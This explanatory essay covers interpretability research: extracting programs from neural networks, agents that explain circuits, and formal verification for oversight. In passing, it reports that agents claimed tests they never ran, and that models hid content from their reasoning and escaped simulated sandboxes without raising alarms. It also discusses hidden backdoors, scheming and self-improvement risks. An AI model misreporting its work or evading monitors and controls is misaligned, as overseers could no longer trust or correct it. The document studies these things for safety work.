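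Researchers can also fail to recognise a correct program because they are looking for a different one. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that methods for finding circuits in large models generally assume that each component performs a single operation, and that they look for algorithms people have specified in advance. If a model uses an algorithm nobody has thought of, these methods will probably miss it.

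One way to check an explanation of a model component is to run the explanation in its place. The research group EleutherAI tried this in *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?* They replaced one MLP of a language model with a transcoder, whose sparsely active units are easier to describe. An automatic pipeline wrote a short English explanation of when each unit is active. A second language model then used the explanations and the surrounding text to predict how active each unit would be, and the rest of the network ran on those predictions.

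The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose about as much as when the researchers set the transcoder's output to zero. Rewriting the residual stream at the same layer gave a similar result. By this measure, the explanations captured almost nothing of what the layer contributed, though each described its unit in plain English. The researchers concluded that the explanations need more detail.

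Small errors add up quickly in such a test. Suppose a transcoder has 10,000 units, of which 50 are active on a given word. If the second model wrongly switches on just 1% of the others, it adds about 100 false activations to the 50 real ones. An explanation may therefore tell a person roughly what a unit does and still be far too vague to run. The English explanations were understandable but too inaccurate when run, while Tan and colleagues' equations did better than skipping a layer but used variables with no known meaning.

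### Complete explanations or practical tools

Researchers disagree about whether complete explanations are still worth pursuing. In the late 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, argues that they are. Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave a programmer with a misleading picture, while a proper debugger quickly exposes wrong assumptions. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and a safety method is more likely to keep working on new systems, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if people understand why it works.

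Gao thinks the field can measure its progress well. Researchers can replace activations with predictions based on explanations, as EleutherAI did, or delete everything outside a proposed circuit. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones. As evidence of progress, Gao compares a 2022 circuit that has more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to OpenAI's sparse models, which need only about half a dozen channels and units for behaviour of similar complexity. But OpenAI trained these models specially to be easy to interpret, and Gao can only guess that the technique will extend to existing ones. A nearer goal is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

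One reader replied that people can't fully understand AI systems, because the systems take in much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. The reader had once hoped that good informal arguments could make up for this, but had become less optimistic because of complications such as self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that researchers delete. The reader still wanted most of this research to continue, so the disagreement is more about the goal than about what to work on next.

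Another reader defended Gao's position, arguing that if developers use a practical tool's warnings to select or train models, they will tend to end up with models that the tool can't read. A deeper understanding might let them find and correct the cause of a problem.

The zero scores fit both views, since the research could be at an early stage or the goal could be impossible. The results on arithmetic somewhat favour the sceptics. If an ordinary model needs thousands of heuristics to do sums that one line of code can do, a complete account of what it does would probably be too long for anyone to read.

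By the time of the essay, some researchers, including a team at Google DeepMind, had turned to more modest aims. Barez's January 2026 research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes tools for finding and correcting specific errors, though the system does not yet exist. In one example, a doctor asks why a medical model suggested a certain diagnosis. The system shows that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, and the doctor replies that this link does not hold for the patient's group. An AI agent then finds the components that caused the error, compares several ways of editing them, applies the one with the fewest side effects and checks the result. Barez would judge the explanations by whether they help experts catch mistakes, which doesn't require a program for the whole model.

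Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, even though researchers can record every weight and activation. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each molecule, and Simon and colleagues want a similar theory of how networks learn, which would predict averages and other coarse statistics. They see this as a complement to the study of circuits. Such a theory might explain why training produces certain kinds of structure, but it would not give an auditor the rules that a particular model follows.

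### AI agents that do the work

Explaining circuits takes experts a lot of time, and researchers have begun to give the work to AI agents. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers whose correct explanations they knew. Other researchers had made these networks by compiling RASP programs into weights, then retraining the networks so that their weights looked more like those of ordinary ones. One network computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. An MLP marks each x, and an attention head averages the marks.

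The agent receives a circuit and some sample inputs and outputs. For each component, it records activations, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by deleting or patching the component. If the test refutes the proposal, it tries again. Finally, it assigns the component one of five labels, describes its role in words and infers the task of the whole circuit. The results with four language models were:

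| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The agents look better when judged by their labels than by their descriptions, but always giving the most common label would be right 44% of the time. The circuits also averaged only about two components, and the agents did not have to find them. The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. They failed more often when testing those proposals, because the test was incomplete, the code crashed or they finished without settling the question.

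Khan and colleagues also tested agents on a circuit for adding three numbers, which other researchers had found in Llama 3 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of its ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. These results are encouraging, but an agent may recall a published circuit from its training data instead of working it out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares an agent's findings with those of human experts on six published circuits and examines the problems with this kind of evaluation. It proposes a measure that needs no expert answers, based on whether components function alike.

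Special tools for looking inside models have not yet given agents a clear advantage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports this for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Agents that study only a model's behaviour may find faults without learning anything about the mechanism.

Agents have made it easier to propose explanations and run experiments, but people still have to check the results. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about work in progress, Chenhao Tan (2025) argued that checking had already become the bottleneck. One agent claimed to have tested a circuit by deleting parts of it, but its code contained no such test. Another treated its finding as validated after checking only whether a component was on the list it had been given. Tan and two colleagues are building a second agent to review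 the first. It checks whether the code follows the plan, whether the results can be reproduced and whether they hold in new cases. They do not yet know how to evaluate the reviewer. If an agent's explanation takes the form of a program, people can at least run it and compare its outputs with the network's, without relying on the agent's account of its experiments.

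## What a program gives an auditor

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has described Olah's long-term aim as a kind of reverse compilation, in which researchers would turn a network's weights back into source code that people can understand. Olah thought this code might be as large as the Linux kernel but would still be faithful to the network. When a reader asked what "faithful" meant, one of Olah's colleagues suggested a requirement that is weaker than fidelity, which is that people should be able to run the code in the network's place without losing accuracy.

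The case for oversight is that people could check such code with methods that already work on other software.

### Written reasoning as a check

People who oversee language models can already read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act, and a second model can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this monitoring, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might not remain possible.

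The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since tested this on new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some have weakened faster than AISI expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

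The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take those students about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

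Watching only a model's actions has become less reliable too. In the weakest of the institute's simulated sandboxes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. (This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of the runs.)

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. A program extracted from a model's weights would describe computation the model performs whether or not it writes anything down. So demand for such programs has grown, but extracting them is as hard as before.

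### What people can do with source code

Suppose researchers have extracted a program from a model that writes software, and that it contains these lines:

```
def respond(request):
    code = write_code(request.task)
    if request.company == "Acme":
        code = remove_input_checks(code)
    return code
```

An auditor could find the fault in several ways:

- They could read these five lines on their own, without knowing how `write_code` works.
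- They could search the program for every place that uses `company`.
- They could run tests and ask a standard tool which lines no test has reached. If no test mentioned Acme, the fourth line would be on the list, and the auditor would want to know when it runs.
- They could compare the program with its previous version. If the developer's latest training run introduced the fault, the comparison would show two new lines. A comparison of the weights would show small changes almost everywhere.
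- They could ask a solver whether `respond` ever returns code without input checks, and it would produce a request from Acme.

Extracted programs may not allow all of this. People can read ordinary software in parts because programmers divided it into parts. Llama 3 8B, however, does arithmetic with thousands of overlapping heuristics, and no single one determines an answer. A search for `company` works only if the program has a variable with that meaning, and the equations fitted to Qwen's layers have no such variable.

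Comparing versions also requires that similar networks give similar programs. Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of consistent descriptions for each circuit in a tiny network. If an extraction method chooses among them more or less arbitrarily, the changed lines may reflect that choice rather than a change in the network. Solvers are less sensitive to these problems because variable names don't affect how well they work, but someone still has to state what to check.

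### Trusting a program without trusting its author

Finding a proof may require a search through an enormous number of candidates, but checking one is quick and mechanical. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, mention a proof checker for all of standard mathematics that has only 300 lines of Python. They propose to use this difference to control AI systems that are more capable than people:

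1. A neural network learns how to do a task.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do.
3. An AI system turns what the network has learned into ordinary code, either by examining the network's weights or by writing down its own knowledge.
4. An AI system proves that the code meets the specification, and a simple checker confirms the proof.

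Special hardware would refuse to run any code that lacked such a proof. The code and the proof could come from an untrusted system, as long as people trust the specification, the checker and the hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the search for proofs to be manageable because large programs consist of smaller parts. If each step of a proof offers two choices, a 40-step proof has about a trillion candidates, while two separate 20-step proofs have about two million in total. This reduction again assumes that the extracted code consists of smaller parts.

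They also argue that their approach may be the only one that can guarantee control. If no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI system may find it. This is correct for a fully specified formal system, but any proof about the real world relies on a simplified model of hardware, people and institutions. A system could meet every condition in the model and still do harm in a way the model omits. Even if a proof exists, it may be too long for anyone to find.

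In *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse proposes having an opaque language model write a readable program that does the same job, rather than translating the network itself. People would then run the program instead of the model. For medical advice, the model could write an expert system, and auditors might be able to verify that no input makes the system recommend homeopathy. The program need not work the way the model does. One reader pointed out that writing such a program should be no harder than interpreting the model, since a complete interpretation would amount to such a program.

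Other readers doubted that such programs could be good enough, because intelligent behaviour may depend on many messy details and hand-written rules tend to break on unusual cases. Skalse replied that the main problem with expert systems was the labour of building them. IBM's Watson took a large team of experts four years, but many copies of a language model could do far more work in a weekend. Skalse also argued that if no readable program can do a task, nobody will fully interpret a network that does it. This second argument is a good reply to people who hope for complete interpretations, but an auditor may get some use from a partial one.

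Some programs would probably have to mix ordinary code with neural networks. A chess program, for instance, can use ordinary code to search through possible moves and a small network to evaluate positions. A language model could write a thousand Python functions that detect features such as a well-protected king, so that the network would have less to do and people would have less to interpret.

Skalse accepts that the language model might hide a backdoor in its code. The proposal therefore works only if auditors can find faults that a capable model has tried to hide, which is harder than finding accidental ones.

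### VIPER: proofs about an extracted decision tree

The best existing example of the whole process, from network to verified program, comes from games and simple control problems. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a network trained to choose actions based on the current state, such as the positions of a ball and a paddle.

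VIPER starts by letting the network play and recording its actions. It then repeats four steps:

1. It trains a decision tree on the recorded states and actions.
2. It lets the tree play several games and records the states that come up.
3. It looks up what the network would have done in each of those states.
4. It adds these examples to the earlier ones.

After a set number of rounds (80 for the video game Pong), the method returns the best-performing tree. The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to situations the network would never reach, and the tree needs to learn how to act in them.

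So far this is an older algorithm called DAGGER. VIPER's improvement is to pay more attention to the states in which a mistake is costly. It gives each state s the weight

```
weight(s) = V(s) - min over a of Q(s, a)
```

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from that state on, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if it first takes action a and then continues as usual. Suppose the network expects a reward of 240 in two states. In one, the ball is about to pass the paddle, and the worst action would reduce the reward to 5, so the weight is 235. In the other, the ball is far away, and the worst action would still allow 239, so the weight is 1. VIPER draws the first state 235 times as often when it trains the next tree.

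Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to show why plain fidelity is a poor guide here. A player starts in the middle of a long corridor. One prize lies down a side passage just before the left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. The network walks left and turns into the passage. A program that always goes left agrees with the network in every state but one, yet wins nothing. One that always goes right wins nearly as much as the network, despite disagreeing with it in almost every state.

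The extracted trees performed about as well as the networks:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Network's score | Tree's score | What the researchers proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far each of five states can shift before the action changes |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | It never loses, after a repair |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps, in a linear approximation |
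| Making a simulated robot run | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 | Nothing |

DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same perfect score on Atari Pong.

The proof for simplified Pong is the most informative. The ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen, and the player loses if the paddle misses it at the bottom. The tree compares single numbers with thresholds, and the ball and paddle move in straight lines, so each step of the game follows one of a limited number of linear formulas. The researchers combined these formulas over 40 steps and used a solver to search for a starting position in the upper half of the screen from which the ball fails to return there within those 40 steps. If no such position exists, the tree never loses, because the same argument applies each time the ball returns.

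The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The decision tree had played perfectly in tests, but even 50 games without a loss would only show, with 95% confidence, that it loses fewer than about 6% of games. The researchers found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action and corrected it by adding one condition at the top of the tree. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked. After each fix, the solver proved in less than five seconds that no losing position remained.

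Bastani and colleagues also compared how long it takes to verify a tree and a network. For each of five states in Atari Pong, they calculated in under three seconds how far the state could shift before the tree changed its action. A leading tool for verifying neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds to do this less precisely for four of the states, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

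A high score did not guarantee stability, the property the researchers wanted to prove. A stable controller reliably brings the pole back upright. In a version of the pole-balancing task, both the network and its tree scored perfectly without being stable, because the score only required that the pole not fall too far. To get a tree they could prove stable, the researchers had to extract it from a conventional control algorithm.

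Many other researchers have adopted VIPER. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends it to several agents that act at once. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAGGER's but still larger than their performance requires.

### How much a person can read

An explicit program can still be too long to understand. In 2016 Zachary Lipton proposed "simulatability" as one meaning of interpretability. A model is simulatable if a person can carry out its computation themselves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that the deep decision trees that VIPER produces fail this standard.

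How much of a program an auditor has to read depends on the question. The tree for Atari Pong has 385 leaves, but an auditor can find out why it moved the paddle up at a particular moment by following one path of at most 16 comparisons. Checking whether it ever does something foolish would mean considering all 385 leaves and how the choices combine over time. The tree for simplified Pong has just 15 tests, few enough to read in minutes. Even so, the researchers found its clearly bad action by examining the solver's counterexample, which showed them where in the tree to look.

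Experience with ordinary software also suggests that people overlook faults in readable code. Tegmark and Omohundro note that serious security flaws keep turning up in basic tools such as ssh, which people use to log in to other computers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years in open-source libraries, whose code anyone can read. These programs had the meaningful names and orderly structure that extracted programs often lack.

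A larger program would be much harder to audit. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. If a person could carefully read 200 lines an hour, 30 million lines would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work. Thousands of programmers can maintain the kernel because each of them knows a part of it and can rely on written descriptions of the rest. A program of the same size, newly extracted from a network, would have no programmers who already knew its parts.

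Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, wants to understand the principles that let a language model talk well enough to sketch, without training a network, a program that talks. He thinks a complete description of the model would not serve this purpose. An explanation of the combustion engine would help a 17th-century scholar understand how a car can move, but a list of all the car's parts would not help much.

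Some readers doubted that such principles exist, since a language model might be a vast collection of heuristics with no equivalent of the engine. One guessed that even a tiny model that writes children's stories would decompile into tens or hundreds of megabytes of tangled code. Another defended detailed descriptions, arguing that a frame-by-frame account of the car's motion would eventually convince the scholar that the car can move, if the scholar knew that sparks ignite fuel and that burning fuel expands.

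Bushnaq asks for something different from what an auditor needs. An auditor might be satisfied to know that a model never does certain things, even without understanding how it can talk. But they may need some of that understanding to recognise a dangerous part. The line `remove_input_checks(code)` looks suspicious only because the function's name describes what it does.

### Proofs written by machines

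AI systems could do much of the checking that people cannot. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to be slow. According to Anthropic, verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, an established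 proof checker, confirmed them. The work took a few weeks.

Nobody is likely to read these proofs, which run to 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). People can still rely on them because the checker has verified every line. This is an advantage over other kinds of machine help, such as a model's summary of a program, which an auditor has to trust or check themselves.

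The proofs also apply to compiled machine code, which few people can read, so a program doesn't have to be readable for a machine to prove things about it. But an extracted program does need a structure that proofs can use, such as VIPER's simple comparisons or the separate functions of a software library. Nobody has shown that a program extracted from a language model would have one.

The guarantees apply only to 239 entry points, about two per library, and only to programs that run as a single thread in a simplified model of Linux on one type of processor. As EconoTimes notes, they do not rule out other bugs. Claude also failed to prove some of its targets. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification and the model is the difficult part. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but a simple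 example supports their argument.

*log who watches the watchers* discusses a file compressor with a machine-checked proof of this property:

```
decompress(compress(data)) == data    # for any data under 1 gigabyte
```

Requiring `decompress` to recover the original input from the output of `compress` does not fully specify a correct compressor. Two functions that return their input unchanged meet this requirement but compress nothing. The requirement also doesn't restrict what `decompress` does with a damaged or malicious file that `compress` did not produce.

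### Why honesty is harder to specify than memory safety

A program is memory-safe if it only reads and writes memory that it is allowed to use. For a list called `buffer`, part of the requirement is that every position i the program uses must satisfy

```
0 <= i < len(buffer)
```

The programming language defines every term in this condition exactly, and a violation happens at a definite step. The same condition applies to a photo editor and a web browser. Tegmark and Omohundro give another example of a property that is fairly easy to state, which is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They contrast such properties with "don't drive humanity extinct", which is harder to state.

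Honesty is closer to the second kind. A first attempt might be

```
claims(output) is a subset of beliefs(state)
```

but no programming language defines `claims` or `beliefs`. Someone would have to write a function that finds every claim in a piece of text, including what it implies or misleadingly omits. They would also have to identify the variables that represent what the system believes. If either definition is wrong, the proof may be valid and the system dishonest.

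Restricting a program's output makes some properties much easier to state. If Skalse's medical program picks treatments from a numbered list, "never recommends homeopathy" means that it never returns certain numbers. But it might describe a homeopathic remedy without using the word "homeopathy" if it writes free text, and the specification would need to cover every such description.

An extracted program could help an auditor check one aspect of a system's honesty. Suppose the program has a variable that holds the system's estimate of a patient's risk. The auditor could then require that the risk the system reports always equals this variable, a condition as easy to state as memory safety. But the auditor would have to know that the variable is the network's actual estimate. Sutter and colleagues found what looked like a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, but the model's addition hardly depended on it.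 A variable that looks like the risk estimate could mislead an auditor in the same way.

### Auditing a replacement and auditing a description

If people run the extracted program instead of the network, proofs about the program apply to the system in use. The repaired tree for simplified Pong never loses, even if it imitates the original network poorly. Poor imitation might make a replacement less useful, but it does not weaken the proof. Skalse's proposal and Tegmark and Omohundro's both rely on replacing the network.

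However, the replacement must cover everything that affects the property. The original network for Atari Pong worked from images, while VIPER's tree reads seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle. Something else has to obtain these numbers from the image. In a robot or a car, that would probably be another neural network, and a proof about the tree would only hold if that network's measurements were right. Similarly, if formulas or code replace only a few components of a language model, the rest of the network can still produce the behaviour that worries an auditor.

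If people keep running the network and use the program only as a description, a proof about the program says much less. For any rule that the system must not break,

```
P(network breaks rule) <= P(program breaks rule) + P(program and network differ)
```

A proof that the program obeys the rule makes the first term on the right zero. Testers usually estimate the second term, the size of the residual. For example, if they found no mismatch in three million random tests, they could bound the residual at about one in a million, and the network would break the rule at most that often. But they could get the same bound without a program or a proof by testing the network directly on those inputs and finding that it never broke the rule. The proof gives a stronger guarantee only when people can also prove that the program and the network match, as researchers have done for small networks and narrow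 sets of inputs.

A description can still show an auditor where to look. An auditor who found the line about Acme could send the network requests from Acme and see whether its code became insecure. This kind of test takes little effort and can either confirm a suspected fault or show that it was a false alarm. Bastani and colleagues found that the original network for simplified Pong did not share the fault they had discovered in the tree, but they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

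## Whether translation makes AI systems more capable

The owner of an AI system may want an extracted program for reasons other than auditing. The program might cost less to run than the network. People who understood it might design better networks, or an AI system might use that understanding to rebuild itself. Researchers have measured running costs, but AI systems redesigning themselves through translation have so far appeared only in arguments and scenarios.

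### When code is cheaper than a network

A transformer does almost the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however easy the task. It needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so Llama 3 8B performs about 16 billion operations to answer "226 - 68 =", while a processor can do the subtraction in one. Code saves computation on this scale when a task has a short exact algorithm. It also saves computation when it can skip most of its steps. For example, VIPER's decision tree for Atari Pong uses only a few of its tests to choose each move.

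Long programs lose much of this advantage because manufacturers design AI chips to multiply matrices. On Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, the matrix units perform nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while the ordinary units manage about 67 trillion 32-bit operations. A program that runs on the ordinary units must therefore use about 15 times less arithmetic to match the network's speed. Branches slow it down further. The chip runs threads in groups of 32 that all carry out the same instruction, so if some threads take the `if` branch and others the `else` branch, the whole group goes through both in turn. An ordinary processor handles branches well, but moving data between the two chips delays the network.

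The gain also depends on how much of the network the code replaces. If the replaced part takes a share s of the running time, the system can become at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast, even if the code takes no time. Replacing a part that takes 10% of the time can therefore speed up the system by at most 11%. Tan and colleagues' equations for four of Qwen's layers raised throughput by 9.8% but worsened perplexity by 2.5 points.

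Developers can save far more memory and time without understanding the network. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. This speeds up generating text one token at a time, because the chip spends most of that time fetching weights from memory. Frantar and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, cut the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 3. The model generated text more than three times as fast, and its perplexity rose only from 8.34 to 8.68.

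Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. *DistilBERT* (Sanh and colleagues, 2019) has 40% fewer parameters than the model it imitates, runs 60% faster and keeps 97% of its score on tests of language understanding. The small network is a surrogate, much like an extracted program, but it is made of matrices, so it suits the chips. It is also as opaque as the original. These models and tests differ from Tan and colleagues', so the comparison is rough, but those differences alone can't explain so large a gap. Owners could combine the methods, though a formula that saves 10% adds little to a threefold speedup.

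A short program for a whole model might change this. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a 2023 debate, Bushnaq argued that such a program should exist. If a network has more weights than training examples and still does well on new examples, he said, the algorithm inside it must have a description shorter than the weights. He contrasted this with a polynomial with 175 billion coefficients fitted to text from the internet, which would have no such description and would fail on anything new. His opponent, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, pointed to chess endgames, which strong players memorise and may have no short description. Bushnaq accepted that parts of a model merely store facts.

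Even if Bushnaq is right, a short program can still take many steps to run, and only a program that takes few steps saves money. For example, a few lines of code can search through billions of chess positions, but a network that has learned to judge positions directly would answer much sooner.

### Code that replaces a model's own calls

A model can also make itself cheaper to use by writing ordinary code, without anyone reading its weights. Suppose a company has a language model sort its invoices, and the model notices that most of them follow a few formats. It writes a program for those formats, which passes the remaining invoices back to the model. The average cost of an invoice is then

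```
cost = code_cost + r * model_cost
```

where r is the share passed back. If the code costs almost nothing to run and r is 0.1, sorting becomes ten times cheaper. If writing and testing the program costs as much as having the model sort 500 invoices, the company recovers this after about 560.

Savings in practice vary widely. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) describes agents connected to many outside tools, which normally read every tool's description before they start. When an agent instead wrote code that looked up only the tools it needed, it used 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000. This is a single illustration from a company that sells such agents. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found smaller savings on web browser tasks. Their agent turned click sequences it often repeated, such as those for finding a product, into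 functions it could call later. It needed 11% to 15% fewer steps and completed more of the tasks.

Code of this kind already speeds up AI development a little. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions go into the next round. One of its programs made a matrix routine used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. Another, which assigns jobs to computers, recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

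In all these cases, most of the checking is automatic. Wang and colleagues' agent tries each function on the task and keeps it only if a language model judges that it worked. AlphaEvolve keeps the programs that score well. Google DeepMind counted engineers' ability to read and debug the scheduling program as an advantage, but none of the three reports gives a figure for how often a person reads the code before it runs. Automatic tests can miss rare faults, just as they can when people compare a program with a network.

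The code would often be easy to read. Language models learned to program from code that people wrote, so the functions they write usually have meaningful names and an orderly structure, unlike equations fitted to a layer of a network. But an owner who introduced the code to save money has little reason to pay someone to review it, unless mistakes are expensive.

Replacing a model's calls with code also changes what a monitor can see. The model no longer writes out its reasoning for each invoice, so a monitor cannot check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It can instead inspect a fixed program that applies the same rules to every invoice. This improves oversight if someone reads the program and weakens it otherwise.

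### What interpretability contributed to H3 and Hyena

An extracted program can lead to better networks even if nobody runs it. In Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Olah contrasts the usual practice of trying many techniques and keeping those that score well with deliberate design based on knowing why a model works. He expected deliberate design to help people avoid failures as well as improve performance. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* makes a similar case for "intentionally designed systems", though the company builds interpretability tools. A partial explanation may be enough to give a designer a useful idea, even if it would not satisfy an auditor.

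The usual example is a pair of designs from Stanford and its collaborators. Attention compares every position in a text with the others, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary, as recurrent networks do, but they used to predict text less well. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, traced part of the gap to two small tasks. One of them came from Anthropic's research on induction heads and requires the network to find an earlier token and repeat what followed it. Existing state-space models struggled with both tasks, so the researchers designed a layer that could do them, called H3:

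```
stored = memory(shift(K) * V)
output = Q * stored
```

Q, K and V are like the queries, keys and values of attention. The `shift` step can delay the keys by one position, so each key-value product links a token to the one after it. The `memory` step adds up these products over the text, and multiplying by the query picks out those that match the current token. An induction head does the same with attention.

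H3 came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity, and a version that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 point. Poli and colleagues used a larger set of such tasks to develop a design without attention in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). The design predicted text as well as a transformer with 20% less training computation, and its main operation was 100 times as fast as attention on texts of 64,000 tokens.

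Interpretability research supplied a test for these designs and a reason to think the test mattered, but not the layer itself. State-space models already existed, and the idea of multiplying keys, values and queries in this way came from earlier work on more efficient forms of attention. Researchers had also used the other task, recalling the value that goes with a given key, for years before anyone described induction heads. They might well have noticed that state-space models were bad at copying without knowing about induction heads.

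The test was also incomplete. *Zoology* (Arora et al., 2023) found that models of this type still predicted text less well than attention models, and that 82% of the gap came from difficulty in recalling information from earlier in the text. An attention model with 70 million parameters recalled such information better than a model without attention 20 times its size. The work still influenced later designs. Mamba, which is widely used, builds on H3, and several open models now combine a few attention layers with layers that need less computation.

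In this case, people got the result by understanding one mechanism well enough to describe it, without extracting a program from weights. The result did not help oversight much, because an H3 network's trained weights are as hard to read as a transformer's.

Few similar cases are known. In 2023, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, said they had seen only two papers that used interpretability to improve language models, both from one laboratory (probably these two). The commenter had since become less sure that such papers would remain rare. Most improvements had come from trying out changes, which costs more as models grow, so researchers may come to rely more on understanding how models work.

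*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts an upper limit on how much interpretability can have contributed to past progress. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of public text collections and public recipes for building and training models, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is a gain of about 44 times, and the recipes account for roughly a third of it on a logarithmic scale. The recipes also include better optimisers and settings, so new designs contributed less than a third, and designs inspired by interpretability contributed even less. However, the study covers only published methods and small models, and companies may have used interpretability in ways they have not disclosed.

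Understanding a model can also make it more useful without improving its performance. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, so opaque models can't be used to make them. He adds that models can predict patterns in DNA and proteins without helping biologists understand those patterns, and that interpretability has begun to help with this.

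### AI systems that understand and redesign themselves

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares considers interpretability research some of the best work that many people can contribute to. But in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he argues that the field will probably find major capability improvements before it learns enough to make AI safe. He guessed that it was not yet close to such discoveries. His argument concerns a future in which the field succeeds, so the small number of examples to date is not strong evidence against it. He also doesn't explain how understanding would lead to more capable systems.

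In his debate with Bushnaq, Segerie suggested that translation could make runaway self-improvement easier. A month earlier, he had criticised most of the supposed benefits of interpretability research in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. If people could write the equivalent of GPT-5 in the programming language C++, he said, they could compile it and optimise its modules. Compiling alone would probably gain little, because networks already run as highly optimised machine code on chips designed for them. Optimising modules is the more plausible danger, because if a program has separate parts with known purposes, an AI system can improve and test one part without retraining the rest. Bushnaq largely agreed that such knowledge would be hazardous and withheld the details of his own ideas.

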